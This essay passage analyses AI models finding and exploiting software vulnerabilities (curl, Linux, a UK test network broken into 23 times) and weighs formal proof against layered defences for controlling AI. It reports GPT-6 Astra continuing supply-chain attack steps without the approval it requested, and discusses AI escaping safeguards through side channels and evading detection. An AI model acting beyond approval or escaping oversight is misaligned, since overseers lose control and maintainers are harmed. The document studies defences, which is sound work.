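The data-transfer program curl is a good test because it is small (176,000 lines of C), runs on billions of devices and has had unusually thorough reviews. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. In May, a Mythos scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity. He said new flaws were getting harder to find, but he did not think nearly all of them had been found.

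He was right. The next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most ever for curl, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells an AI bug finder. By 24 August, Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had no more vulnerabilities to report. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE then ran its own system and within days found six vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers. Fort is promoting his company's product, but the CVE numbers and Stenberg's public post about the empty reports support his account. On 5 November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

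After repeated scans with the same tool, an empty report is weak evidence that no flaws remain. The flaws that the tool is good at finding get fixed after each scan, so those left are increasingly ones it cannot detect. A tool that detects different kinds of flaws may find them immediately, and an attacker may have such a tool.

The severity of the findings is more encouraging, since Anthropic's service rated 44 of the 45 as low and one as medium. Thinning out curl's flaws may therefore have removed most of the dangerous ones, or at least most of those that current tools can find. The work has also exhausted the people doing it. In October, Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) described the main developers as overloaded and the reports as endless. The project now asks people to report minor vulnerabilities publicly so that outsiders can help.

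Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the fix. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, writes in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favours defenders if they can write fixes and deliver them quickly. In April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found. A published fix can increase the danger for a while, because attackers can use it to locate the flaw. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos choose 40 known Linux flaws that looked exploitable, and it wrote working attacks for more than half.

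Developers have since been fixing vulnerabilities faster. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in October, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). On 24 November, Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. None of the weaknesses these attacks exploited was new. Real attackers still seem to succeed well enough with flaws that defenders know about but have not dealt with.

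### Flaws in memory-safe code

AI systems have also found memory errors in programs written in memory-safe languages. Carlini and colleagues describe one in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps cloud customers separate on shared hardware. A malicious customer could write outside their assigned memory and easily crash the machine, but Mythos could not build a working attack that did more. The error was in an unsafe operation, which such a program cannot avoid because it must control the hardware directly.

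One case doesn't show how common these errors are. Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory errors, which are easy to confirm, and on critical software, most of which is in C or C++, so their results aren't a fair comparison between languages. The location of this flaw does fit the far lower vulnerability rate Google measured for Android's Rust code.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more direct test, in which a Claude agent was told to attack lean-zip, a compression library. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file of up to a gigabyte returns the original. The proofs and documentation were removed so that the Claude agent would not know the code was verified. It ran the library 105 million times on varied inputs in about 19 hours.

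It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on to run. It also found that a tiny file claiming to contain an enormous amount of data could crash lean-zip. The crash was in the code that reads archive files, and nobody had proved anything about that code.

The theorem about compression does not cover memory, so the absence of memory errors is mostly due to the language. Testing with random inputs is also a poor way to find the rarest errors. But both errors were outside what the proofs covered, as were those in CompCert and the verified distributed systems. A flaw in a shared runtime can expose many programs at once, though a single repair also protects them all.

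Memory safety does not prevent errors in a program's logic. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos found ways to log into web applications without a password and flaws in encryption libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real products and describes, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a phone on which an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them. Preventing such errors requires a specification of who may do what, as in Amazon's access policies.

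### A hardened network, broken into 23 times

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from its hardest test of AI hacking ability, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. The network followed many standard defensive practices, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier tests, the institute did not plant a weak route for models to find.

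The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times and GPT-6 Astra 11 times. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

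Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78%. This looks much more like the table's last column, where thinned-out defences fail almost every time, than the 25% seen with three layers against a weaker attacker. Layers may also explain the abrupt change between models. If a model's chance of passing each of three layers rises from 20% to 90%, its chance of passing all three rises from under 1% to 73%.

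Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally restrict help with hacking. Nobody was watching the network for intruders. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though it gave them no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. The institute considers the result a lower limit on what the models can do.

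Zero Energy tested conventional hardening, so it does not show how the models would fare against barriers proved correct. It also covered only one network, and all 23 successful runs may have depended on the same few weaknesses.

Irregular's results suggest that the most carefully defended products still withstand attacks by AI models. Its tests used current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest group. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. One of the successful attacks was on a browser, but Irregular had switched off its sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to get past the sandbox.

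The Linux kernel provides similar evidence for layered defences. Mythos found many memory errors that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's other defences stopped it from exploiting any of them that way, even after several thousand scans. It was more successful when it started with an ordinary user's account. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four flaws to take full control of the machine.

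Carlini and colleagues expect hard barriers to remain important, but they expect defences that merely make an attack tedious to lose much of their value, since a model can work through tedious steps quickly. The distinction is useful but imprecise. They count the random placement of the kernel in memory as a hard barrier, yet Mythos got around it by using another flaw to find the kernel.

### Dougherty's case for proof as one layer

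Quinn Dougherty supports guaranteed-safe AI as one imperfect layer of defence, because proof can close the gap between a program and its specification but not the gap between the specification and what people need from the program in the real world. Even a system with perfectly verified parts therefore needs other defences.

For example, a proof that a login system admits only people with a valid password does not stop an attacker who has stolen one. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Dougherty also worries about side channels, which leak a system's secrets in ways its specification does not cover, such as through how long a calculation takes.

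He would use proofs to harden the software that other safety measures depend on, such as the programs people use to log into remote machines, rather than to prove that an AI system is itself well behaved. He would also let a powerful AI affect the world only through code that it has proved to meet its overseers' specification. He thinks a vastly superhuman AI could probably still escape through a side channel, but he is betting that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous.

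Independent tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show why such a restriction has to be outside the model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in some tests, the model asked for permission, received no approval and continued anyway. A gateway like Amazon's or an interpreter like CaMeL's can block an action even if the model tries to continue without approval.

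The opposing view is that a superhuman optimiser needs only one remaining gap to defeat the safeguards. In the model, its chance of finding each flaw approaches 100%, so removing 99.9% of the flaws is no safer than removing 90%, and developers would have to remove them all. Tegmark and Omohundro relied on similar reasoning when they called proof the only path to controllable AGI. Omohundro would still rather try to close the gap between the specification and the real world than settle for layers of partial safeguards.

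This is a serious objection to relying on thinning out. But if it is right, it also counts against guaranteed-safe AI, because nobody can prove that a world model includes everything that matters. The objection would then be a reason not to build or run such a system at all, rather than to prefer one kind of check over another.

Short of that extreme, partial defences can still delay attackers and give warning. Detection limits the number of attempts, which has a large effect in the model. Current systems seem to be improving less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though the newer model was much better at finding and exploiting flaws. The set of tasks was small, and a future model could improve suddenly, as happened with Zero Energy.

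Delaying an attacker helps only if someone responds in time. In a typical run, Zero Energy's defences held off GPT-6 Astra for almost two days and GPT-6.2 Astra for less than one. A security team that noticed the intruder within an hour could have cut off either model, but a team that reviewed its records weekly would have been too late for both. After the test, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Taking a system off the internet puts all its flaws, including undiscovered ones, out of a remote attacker's direct reach.

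Hardened infrastructure helps whether or not anyone controls the AI attacking it. Dougherty argues that a verified power grid could slow down an AI that had escaped its developers, and that this threat might justify much more expensive protection than ordinary attackers do. Hardening helps most when an AI can only do harm through a computer system that defenders can verify, and much less when it can do harm by persuading people.

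### The cost of false confidence

A partial guarantee can also do harm if people believe it covers more than it does. Suppose a check reduces the chance that an AI agent causes serious damage from 10% to 2% per task, and the agent's owners respond by giving it ten times as many tasks of the same kind. The expected number of serious failures doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 for each original task, even though the check works as promised.

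Experts can overestimate defences. The head of the AI Security Institute said his team had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer, and the people who built it knew its design in detail. Verified software can mislead experts too. In the xv6 project, a valid proof about surviving crashes turned out to prove nothing about users' files. Someone who heard only that lean-zip was "verified" might reasonably have assumed that the verification covered reading archive files.

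These cases show that people misjudge what a defence covers, but not how often they take greater risks as a result. Measuring that would require comparing how people use similar systems with and without a partial guarantee. The danger is probably greatest when the guarantee is good, because if a check fails only once in several years, its users get few reminders to be careful and have time to remove the other layers of defence.
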